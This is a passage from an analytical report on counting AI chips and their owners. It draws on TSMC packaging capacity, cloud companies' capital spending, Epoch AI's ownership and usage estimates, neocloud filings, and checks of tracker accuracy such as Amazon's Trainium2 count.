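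This match is too loose to distinguish 1.6 million chips from 2 million, but it is better at exposing large errors. At $7,800 each, $29.2 billion would pay for at most 3.7 million chips, even if Nvidia had no other costs. Nvidia's Blackwell figures made it easy to mistake dies for chips, and someone who did so would count 3.6 million chips. Those would cost $28 billion, leaving almost nothing for networking, CPUs and assembly.

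The price of memory is the weakest assumption. Memory prices rose in 2026, so Nvidia may have paid more than the top of Epoch AI's range. At $30 per gigabyte, the memory in 1.8 million chips would cost about $15.6 billion. That would reduce "everything else" to $7.3 billion and the maximum number of chips to about 2.4 million.

### Packaging capacity as a second count

Analysts also count AI chips at the packaging stage. TSMC's main method for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC places the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base that carries signals between them, then mounts the assembly on a larger board. Most leading AI chips need CoWoS or something similar, while phone chips and most ordinary processors do not. Packaging capacity is therefore a more specific measure of AI chips than wafer production. The calculation is:

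chips = packaging wafers × chips per wafer × share that pass testing

As an invented example, if TSMC packages 30,000 wafers a month for one designer, with 16 chips on each, and 95 percent of the chips work, the designer gets about 456,000 working chips a month, or 1.4 million a quarter. This estimate doesn't depend on the designer's revenue or prices, so it provides a separate check on a revenue model.

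Packaging capacity is a good guide to output only when the packaging lines are full, as they were in 2026. Wei told investors in July that capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". But TSMC does not publish how many wafers it can package. Investment banks such as Morgan Stanley and research firms such as TrendForce and SemiAnalysis estimate the number from equipment orders, factory plans and conversations with suppliers, and some also estimate each customer's share. Several of these firms may rely on the same contacts, so agreement between their figures is weaker evidence than it appears.

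TSMC publishes the approximate share of its revenue that comes from packaging, which shows the direction of growth. The share was about 8 percent in 2024 and slightly over 10 percent in 2025, and TSMC forecast in January that it would reach the low teens in 2026. Packaging revenue rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to more than $12 billion in 2025, and will be around $20 billion in 2026 if the January forecast still holds. Higher prices and more complex packages account for some of this increase, so the number of chips has probably grown more slowly.

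The number of chips per wafer is also changing. Chipmakers measure package size in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimeters. Wei said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages of five reticles and developing versions of nine and 14. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer of about 70,700 square millimeters has room for 16 packages of five reticles but only nine packages of nine reticles. An analyst who kept using the old number of chips per wafer would count too many chips, though each of the larger ones would probably be more powerful.

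A count based on TSMC's packaging capacity will also miss chips that other companies package. When an analyst asked in July about EMIB-T, Intel's competing packaging technology, Wei welcomed it as a way to relieve the shortage. TSMC would still sell the wafers for many of those chips, so its wafer revenue would include them.

TSMC's expansion plans are evidence of longer-term demand. In July it raised its 2026 capital expenditure budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, with 10 to 20 percent for packaging, testing, mask making and similar work. Wei said TSMC does not simply add up customers' forecasts, because each may be sincere while the total is unrealistic. Its spending therefore reflects its own judgment of demand, which makes it more informative than any one customer's announcement. However, the factories may take years to reach full production.

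### Server makers' monthly sales

Server makers come near the end of the supply chain, so their sales indicate when chips are being built into working machines. Taiwanese server makers such as Hon Hai and Quanta had to report October revenue by November 10, a week before Nvidia reported results for the quarter ending October 25.

SemiAnalysis estimates a rack of 72 B200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. If a server maker's monthly revenue rose by $3.2 billion and the whole increase came from such racks, it would have sold about 1,000 of them, containing about 72,000 chips. But some of the increase may come from other products. Hon Hai, for example, also assembles iPhones, and new phones raise its sales in the fall.

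Contract terms can distort the figure even more. A server maker that buys GPUs and resells them inside a rack may record the rack's full price as revenue. If the cloud company buys the GPUs and supplies them for assembly, the server maker may record little more than its own parts and labor. Switching between these arrangements could make revenue rise or fall sharply even if the number of racks stayed the same.

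Server sales still help show whether finished chips are piling up unused, which TSMC's revenue cannot show. Wei said in July that TSMC was checking the progress of data centers to make sure its chips did not end up in storage. In October, Wei added that TSMC had sent staff to check construction and power supplies at US sites and that the feedback was good. TSMC has an interest in investors believing that demand is strong, so rising server sales provide useful independent support for Wei's account.

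### Memory makers' profits

In principle, shipments of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could provide another estimate of the number of chips. The 1.8 million B300-class chips in the cost calculation would need about 518 million gigabytes of this memory. South Korean memory makers report percentage changes in volume and price for broad types of memory, but they don't regularly publish how many gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory they ship.

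Samsung published preliminary third-quarter results on October 8, 2026, the same day TSMC published its September revenue. Samsung's operating profit rose 783 percent from a year earlier to 107.4 trillion won, and its revenue rose 127 percent to 195 trillion won, 권 reported. These totals cover the whole company, including its phones and televisions.

The growth rates imply that Samsung's operating profit rose from about 14 percent of revenue to 55 percent in a year. Selling more units could hardly have caused that increase without a large rise in prices. The results are therefore strong evidence that memory was scarce and expensive, but they are little help in estimating how many AI chips used that memory.

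TSMC's revenue is less exposed to this problem. On the July call, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin and said TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five. TSMC's prices change, and it charges more per wafer for newer processes, but its revenue is likely to follow physical production more closely than a memory maker's does.

### Chips whose designers report no sales

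Supplier accounts are most useful for chips that their designers never report as product sales. Broadcom orders Google's TPUs from TSMC, according to Epoch AI, so TSMC counts the revenue from making them under AI accelerators and high-performance computing. It counts revenue from Amazon's custom chips the same way.

An analyst can estimate these chips together by subtracting Nvidia's and AMD's share from TSMC's AI accelerator revenue, but a small error in that share can cause a larger percentage error in the remainder. For example, if the total is $22 billion and Nvidia and AMD account for $15 billion, $7 billion is left for the other designers. If Nvidia and AMD actually account for $17 billion, only $5 billion is left, so raising their share by 13 percent lowers the estimate for the other designers by 29 percent.

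The subtraction still limits how much computing power could be missing from designers' accounts. A hidden program as large as Nvidia's would need so many wafers and so much packaging and memory that known customers' orders would no longer account for the suppliers' totals. A program a twentieth of that size could easily go unnoticed. Supplier accounts also can't separate Google's chips from Amazon's or show where either company installed them. Those details require evidence from the buyers.

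## What do the cloud companies' spending reports show about who owns the chips?

Five US companies (Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Their accounts show how much they spend on buildings and equipment, but almost never how many chips they bought. Converting that spending into chip counts gives a very wide range of estimates, so outsiders estimate ownership mainly by dividing the chip designers' sales among buyers, and use the buyers' spending as a check.

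### Where computing appears in the accounts

The most useful figure is capital expenditure, which appears in the cash flow statement as purchases of property and equipment. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 114 percent from a year earlier. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September and planned to spend $195 billion to $205 billion over the full year. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

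A dollar of capital expenditure buys more computing at some companies than at others. Epoch AI points out that a large minority of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Oracle leases its data centers and told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending went to equipment for them, so a billion dollars of Oracle's spending probably buys more chips than a billion of Amazon's.

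Microsoft's capital expenditure for July to September 2025 was $34.9 billion, including finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases. According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), chief financial officer Amy Hood said that roughly half went on GPUs and CPUs and the rest on long-lived assets, including leases for large data center sites. These leases can run for up to 20 years, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*. When a lease begins, Microsoft adds years of future rent to that quarter's total, even if it has not bought any chips for the building.

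The notes to a company's annual accounts usually divide property and equipment into classes such as buildings, servers and assets under construction. Growth in the server class is a better guide to computing power than total spending, but the class includes ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and the company subtracts machines it has scrapped.

Other notes list what the company has promised to pay for later. Alphabet's 10-Q for the third quarter of 2026 lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet begun (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The purchase commitments span many years and cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so analysts can't convert them into a number of chips. The leases are a more specific signal, because a company that leases a new data center will need equipment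 to fill it.

### From Alphabet's spending to a number of chips

Alphabet's third-quarter spending shows how much uncertainty comes from converting dollars into a number of chips. The calculation multiplies the $51.4 billion by the share spent on servers, then by the share of those servers that are for AI. It splits the result between Nvidia's chips and Google's own TPUs, then divides each part by the price of one chip plus that chip's share of the server's cost.

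Each step needs an assumption:

- **Servers, 50 to 65 percent of spending.** Alphabet put servers at about 60 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2024, and Microsoft's "roughly half" suggests a lower limit.
- **AI, 70 to 90 percent of server spending.** This is a guess, because Alphabet does not separate AI servers from the rest.
- **Nvidia, 30 to 50 percent of AI server spending.** Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and accounted for about 9 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue, or some $18 billion. If the rest of the server doubled the cost of each TPU, Nvidia's share was about 40 percent.
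- **Nvidia price, $40,000 to $55,000.** This range reflects the reported prices of 72-chip racks, adjusted for the newer B300.
- **TPU price, $15,000 to $27,000.** Google took delivery of about 2 million TPUs in 2025 at roughly $6,000 each, before other server parts, and the lower figure allows for those parts and a newer chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a seventh-generation TPU costs 44 percent less to own and run than a comparable Nvidia chip. Taking 44 percent off a $49,000 Nvidia chip gives the higher figure.

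| | Fewest chips | Most chips |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $51.4 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Share spent on servers | 50% | 65% |
| Share of server spending for AI | 70% | 90% |
| AI server spending | $18 billion | $30 billion |
| Nvidia's share | 50% | 30% |
| Nvidia chips | 160,000 at $55,000 | 230,000 at $40,000 |
| TPUs | 330,000 at $27,000 | 1.4 million at $15,000 |
| Total chips | 0.5 million | 1.6 million |
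| H100-equivalents | 1.2 million | 3.8 million |

The highest count is more than three times the lowest, even though the starting figure is exact. Prices have the largest effect, and moving them from the top of their ranges to the bottom raises the count by 70 percent. The server share and the AI share each change it by about 30 percent, and the split with Nvidia changes it by about 15 percent. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the true number is probably closer to the middle of the range, around 0.9 million chips.

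Supply-side estimates help narrow the range. Epoch AI reports that some analysts forecast deliveries of more than 4 million TPUs in 2026, and it expects about 600,000 of those to go to the AI developer Anthropic. That would leave Google an average of at least 850,000 a quarter, far more than the 330,000 in the low case.

But Google may not keep all of those TPUs. It has begun selling complete TPU systems to customers, and companies record goods for sale as inventory, not capital expenditure. Rijo notes that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but TPU systems held for sale would be an obvious reason. Capital expenditure excludes these chips, while a count of TPU deliveries wrongly includes them in Google's total.

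### How Epoch AI divides chips among owners

Epoch AI's ownership database, announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), works in the opposite direction. It starts with the number of chips each designer sold and divides them among buyers. Custom chips are easy to assign. Through 2025, the database assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, to Amazon.

Nvidia's chips are harder to assign to owners. Nvidia told investors several times in 2024 and 2025 that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data center revenue, and it now reports a similar total each quarter in its new Hyperscale category. Epoch AI relies on analysts to divide that half among companies. Bloomberg analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft provided 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3 percent, Amazon 7.5 percent and Alphabet 5.6 percent. The research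 firm Omdia counted chips instead and found a similar pattern for 2024, with 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

| Share of Nvidia's data center revenue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI had no equally recent analyst estimates for most of 2025, so it adjusted the shares until they fit both Nvidia's statements and the buyers' spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia equipment would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025 than in 2024. That seemed unlikely while Meta was rapidly building AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised the share to 13 percent. It also raised Oracle's share because so much of Oracle's spending goes to equipment.

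A second calculation, based directly on capital expenditure, attributed 11 percent of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to Meta and 18 percent to Microsoft. Epoch AI adopted shares about a sixth higher. The spending evidence supports the ranking of the two companies and the rough size of their purchases, but it isn't precise enough to resolve a difference of two or three percentage points. It is even weaker for Google and Amazon, which also buy large numbers of chips they design themselves.

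Epoch AI makes one more correction, because the largest buyers probably pay less per chip:

chips per dollar, relative to the market average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here *h* is the hyperscalers' share of the market and *d* is their discount. If they have half the market and a 10 percent discount, they get about 6 percent more chips than the average price implies (0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06).

In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together controlled about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate put their share at 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Because the later estimate also raised the early 2024 figure, part of the difference between the two estimates comes from revised data rather than new purchases.

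Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of its total comes from TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Google's stock at the end of 2025 at 5 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 4.3 million to 5.9 million, which implies a world total of about 20 million. Ranking by capital expenditure in 2025 would wrongly put Microsoft, at $110 billion, ahead of Google, at about $90 billion, because TPUs cost Google much less than Nvidia's chips for the same computing power.

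Epoch AI can't identify the owners of roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. Many are probably neoclouds, including foreign companies that build national AI projects with government backing. A few buyers voluntarily disclose how much computing power they have. Tesla, for example, told investors that it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025. Epoch AI lists chips smuggled into mainland China separately, and estimates that they totaled between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025.

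### Joint ventures, leases and guarantees

At many newer data centers, more than one company could be said to own the computing. For example, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or share the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Oracle reportedly buys all the computing equipment there, and OpenAI uses it. Oracle's capital expenditure includes the chips but not the building, and neither appears among OpenAI's assets.

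Press reports about such projects can mix these costs together. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene. Epoch AI calculated that this many chips, with their racks and networking, should cost about $20 billion, so the reported sum may have included other equipment or a larger site. Dividing $40 billion by the usual price per chip would have given about 800,000 chips, twice the reported number.

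Technology companies also build data centers through joint ventures or special purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to own and finance a single project. Outside investors put up much of the money, and the technology company signs a contract to use the site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cites some of xAI's data centers and Meta's planned Hyperion site as examples. If the separate company's accounts are not consolidated with the technology company's, the assets it buys may never appear in the technology company's capital expenditure. Epoch AI informally assigns the chips in such data centers to the technology company that controls them, and advises against using its figures to judge financial ownership.

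Alphabet's filing lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, under which Google would have to pay if, for instance, a tenant failed to pay its rent. Such a guarantee is evidence that a data center is being built, but Google may not own or use the chips in it. Rijo also found that Alphabet expects $16.8 billion of future revenue from a contract with a joint venture called Crux AI. If Crux AI buys TPU systems under that contract, the chips will belong to a company in which Google has a minority share.

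This makes the division of chips among owners less certain, but a count of total production still includes them because Nvidia or Broadcom records the sale. If an agreement required each government to declare the chips its companies owned, the rules would need to specify whether the investor, the operator or the tenant should declare them.

### Who uses the chips

Ownership is also a poor guide to which AI developers have the most computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. The AI laboratories at Google and Meta share their parent companies' chips with advertising, search and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer used at the end of 2025. The table compares those figures with Epoch AI's estimates of what the companies owned, all in millions of H100-equivalents.

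| Developer | Owned by the developer or its parent | Used by the developer | 90% range for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | about 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world total. Some of the rest was not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that only about 70 percent of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, because of the delay between delivery and installation.

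OpenAI's figure comes from electricity. The company disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts once its share of the server and other computing equipment is included. A Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack draws about 2,090 watts and does 2.5 times as much work. This sets two limits for the end of 2025:

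- 1.9 gigawatts ÷ 1,450 watts = 1.3 million H100s
- 1.9 gigawatts ÷ 2,090 watts = 910,000 Blackwells, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI had a mix of chip generations. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier, which gives the estimate of 1.74 million. It is also unclear what "1.9 gigawatts" covers. Epoch AI thinks it most likely covers only the computing equipment, but gives a 10 percent chance that it also includes cooling and other building systems. In that case, the equipment would draw less power and the number of chips would be lower.

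OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a largely separate check on the estimate from power. Dividing that spending by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6 percent of the power estimate. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where spending gives 506,000 and power gives 384,000, partly because OpenAI's computing was growing so fast that its spending over the whole year was a poor measure of what it had in December.

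Nvidia gave a hint of OpenAI's importance in its annual report. It said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia did not name the company or give a percentage.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. It comes mainly from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42 percent as much as OpenAI. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's custom chips. But OpenAI was describing a competitor while seeking money from the memo's readers, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

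Google DeepMind's computing power is hard to estimate because it has to be separated from the rest of Alphabet's. Alphabet's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's computing for machine learning went to the cloud business in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models as well as chips rented to other firms, so Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's share of each half. Its range for DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, even though its range for Google's total stock is fairly narrow.

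### What CoreWeave and SpaceX publish

Neoclouds, companies that specialize in AI computing, can be much more informative than the hyperscalers. CoreWeave, the largest, disclosed its number of GPUs and its power capacity in its S-1, the document a company files with the SEC before it first sells shares to the public.

| End of year | GPUs | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 megawatts |
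| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |
| 2025 | not published | 850 megawatts |

CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts during 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of the new chips were H100s or H200s, so we can use this real-world figure to check the estimate of about 1,450 watts that Epoch AI derived from server specifications. The two differ by about 1 percent, which makes the estimate for OpenAI more credible because it depends on the same conversion.

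CoreWeave gave power figures but no GPU counts in its 2025 results. Epoch AI used the extra 490 megawatts to estimate that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of the year, equivalent to 781,000 H100s. At typical rental prices, and with customers using 80 percent of the capacity, those GPUs would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

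CoreWeave's filings also contain clues about who rents the chips. One unnamed customer, which Epoch AI says is almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72 percent of revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, that customer provided 45 percent of about $2 billion in revenue, another (probably OpenAI) provided 20 percent, and no one else exceeded 10 percent. CoreWeave didn't report Meta's share, but because it has to disclose large customers, Meta must have spent less than $200 million that quarter. Meta had signed a contract worth about $2.3 billion a year, so at most a third of the contracted capacity could have been in use.

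After acquiring xAI, SpaceX became the clearest case of a listed company that contains a major AI developer. SpaceX reported in its May 2026 S-1 that its two Colossus data centers near Memphis provide about 1 gigawatt of computing power. Other company statements put Colossus 1 at 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, equal to about 276,000 H100s. Because of these disclosures, Epoch AI's estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest range of the five developers.

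The S-1 is less helpful on rented computing. It reports that SpaceX's GPU depreciation rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, but it combines cloud rental with other infrastructure costs. From the combined figures, Epoch AI could say only that xAI probably rented the equivalent of 30,000 to 120,000 H100s.

SpaceX has since begun renting out its computing power. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Under a separate deal, Google will rent 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October. If these are Blackwells, Google is paying about $4.50 an hour for the equivalent of one H100. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis had found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-hour for long contracts. An analyst who knew only the monthly payment and used the 2025 prices would conclude that Google had rented about three times as many chips as it did.

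This matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, because reported cloud spending is one of the few kinds of evidence about both. Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. At constant prices, that would buy roughly three times the computing power. It would buy much less if OpenAI had to pay a rate close to the one in Google's deal for its new capacity. A prospectus from either developer could show how much computing power its spending buys if it gave capacity in gigawatts as well as spending in dollars, as CoreWeave's did.

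## How do independent trackers fill the gaps, and how accurate are they?

Google and Amazon do not regularly publish how many of their own AI chips they install, and AMD reports its AI chips together with other products. Independent trackers estimate these numbers from suppliers' revenue, executives' remarks, satellite images and analysts' reports. Their world total is more reliable than their figures for individual chips, one of which turned out to be 79 percent too high.

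### Who counts the chips

Epoch AI publishes its estimates, methods and much of its code, and anyone may reuse the data. Many other detailed counts are commercial products. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, sells models of AI chip production and of data centers. It says it told clients in August 2025 about a large rise in Google's TPU orders, and in September that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed this in October. The firm was evidently well informed, but it has more reason to publicize its successes than its mistakes, and outsiders can't inspect its models. Omdia, which counted Nvidia chips by buyer for 2024, also sells its research.

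Some groups count computing power for narrower purposes. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, makes estimates for policy questions, such as how much computing power a change in export rules would send to China. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, sorts each owner's Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced. Its stated unit is the GPU die, but it counts a Blackwell rack as 72 GPUs even though the rack's 72 chips contain 144 dies.

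Another approach is to list large computing clusters site by site, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did. Such a list can miss clusters its compilers have not found or confirmed. For this reason, the Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound when it charted cluster data from Epoch AI.

The trackers are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Epoch AI relies heavily on analysts' public research and warns that its work is no substitute for their paid research. It uses SemiAnalysis figures in its estimates of Nvidia's prices, Amazon's production and Huawei's output. If Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree on one of these, it may only be because they used the same number.

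### Google's TPUs

Google buys most of its TPUs from Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts with the AI chip revenue that Broadcom reports each quarter. Part of that revenue comes from networking chips. Broadcom's executives have said that custom AI processors make up roughly 65 to 70 percent of the total, and Epoch AI then estimates how much of that share came from Google.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
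|---|---|---|
| Broadcom's AI chip revenue | $12.2 billion | about $20 billion |
| Revenue from custom chips | $8–8.5 billion | about $13 billion |
| Google's part | $7–7.5 billion | $12–13 billion |

For 2024, Epoch AI could estimate Google's spending on TPUs by subtracting the spending of Meta, the other main customer, from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue. Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. For 2025, Epoch AI made two rougher estimates. If Google's spending on TPUs grew as fast as its capital expenditure, by about 75 percent, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. If Google provided about 90 percent of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, it spent about $12 billion. The lower end of the range is more plausible because $13 billion would leave nothing for Broadcom's other customers.

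Neither company publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor die, the memory, TSMC's packaging and the remaining parts and assembly, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Epoch AI's central estimate of Broadcom's margin on custom chips is 60 percent, which means a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. The same chip sells for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent. For the same revenue, the estimated chip count is therefore 43 percent higher at a 50 percent margin than at 65 percent. Tan told investors in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins close to Broadcom's overall 75 percent, while the bank UBS estimated 55 percent. On a call in 2026, Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45 to 50 percent.

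| TPU | Manufacturing cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

One semiconductor research firm gave prices close to these medians for the v5e, v5p and v6e, but it put the v7 at only $8,000, while two other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. At $8,000, the same revenue would correspond to 50% more chips than at $12,000.

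The count also depends on which chips Google was buying, since $3 billion buys about 730,000 of the v6e but 250,000 of the v7. Epoch AI believes, partly from conversations with experts, that Google's suppliers switch quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. A quick switch makes the mix easier to model, but an analyst who gets the date wrong can assign months of revenue to the wrong chip.

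Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, the most recent estimate, calculates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026. That was about 65 percent more than in the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. Alphabet's spending for July to September gives a much less precise estimate of 330,000 to 1.4 million TPUs, with 800,000 near the middle. This is only a rough check because the two counts cover different months and Broadcom's shipments may include TPUs for other buyers.

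Broadcom's revenue is becoming a less complete record of TPU production. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) reported, citing the bank Macquarie, that Tan had acknowledged losing part of the TPU work as Google turned to more suppliers. Broadcom is also selling more custom chips to other companies, and HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78 percent in 2026. An analyst who kept using 90 percent would overcount Broadcom's TPUs by about 15 percent and miss all TPUs from other suppliers.

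### AMD's AI chips

AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data center business, which sells both ordinary server processors and its Instinct AI chips. The company disclosed that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that the MI300 family of Instinct chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI spread the annual total over the year by assuming that the AI chips' share of data center revenue rose steadily.

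| 2024 | Data center revenue | AI chips' share | AI chip revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $2.34 billion | about 30% | about $0.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $2.83 billion | about 36% | just over $1 billion |
| Third quarter | $3.55 billion | about 42% | about $1.5 billion |
| Fourth quarter | $3.86 billion | about 47% | about $1.8 billion |

AMD's main AI chip that year, the MI300X, cost $10,000 to $15,000. If all $5 billion came from this chip, AMD sold about 330,000 to 500,000. The annual revenue figure is firm, but those for the first, third and fourth quarters are guesses made to fit AMD's two disclosures.

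Epoch AI had no equivalent annual figure for 2025 and could no longer safely assume a steady rise, because new US export controls blocked a chip that AMD had designed for China and demand for another model was weak. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip revenue fell to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter, then recovered to roughly $2 billion in the third, when the MI350 series arrived. An MI350X costs $22,000 to $25,000, nearly twice as much as an MI300X, so applying the MI300X price to MI350X revenue would nearly double the chip count. Even an error of that size would barely change the world total, because AMD sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

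### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon's Trainium2 is the best test of how well a tracker can count a chip with no reported sales, because Amazon disclosed a number after Epoch AI had published its estimate.

The original estimate in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) started from two data center campuses that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that these campuses would hold 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by early January 2026. The researchers judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, and estimated a total of 2 million to 3 million, with 2.5 million as the central estimate.

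On February 5, 2026, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI adopted that number, and its later estimate for the two campuses at the end of 2025 was also lower.

| | First estimate | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 chips at the two campuses | 1.3 million | 1.03 million |
| Campuses' share of all Trainium2 chips | 52% | 74% |
| All Trainium2 chips | 2.5 million | 1.4 million |

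The first estimate of the number of chips at Amazon's Indiana campus was about 26 percent too high. It assumed that Amazon would meet its goal of having 1 million chips there by the end of the year. Epoch AI now estimates that the campus had about 714,000 chips in late December.

The guess about the campuses' share caused the larger error, and on its own would have made the total 42 percent too high. Omdia had given it some support by estimating that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own AI chips in 2024. The two campuses had not yet opened, which suggested many chips were elsewhere. But Omdia did not separate Trainium2 from older, much weaker chips, and Epoch AI now thinks only about 300,000 Trainium2 chips date from 2024.

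A supply-chain forecast would have given a better answer. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used allocations of TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI thought this was probably too low because the two campuses alone seemed to hold 1.3 million. Adding the 300,000 chips from 2024 to Morgan Stanley's forecast gives 1.4 million to 1.7 million, close to what Amazon disclosed.

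Amazon's figure is slightly ambiguous. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure is for early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI suggests allowing for about 10 percent error. If Amazon meant running chips and installation took three months, it might have received another 300,000 or so, which would still leave the total far below 2.5 million.

The range was a more serious failure than the central estimate because even its lower end was 43 percent above the disclosed number. Epoch AI had warned that it was least confident about Trainium, yet the range was proportionally narrower than most of its 90 percent intervals. One case can't establish a typical error, but it is sensible to allow for a factor of two in either direction when a chip has neither reported sales nor a supplier's revenue to base an estimate on. That applies to Amazon's newer Trainium3,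 Microsoft's Maia chips and, to some extent, Huawei's Ascend series. The TPU and AMD estimates should be more accurate because they start from revenue in audited accounts, although neither company has published a unit count to confirm this.

### How the ranges are calculated

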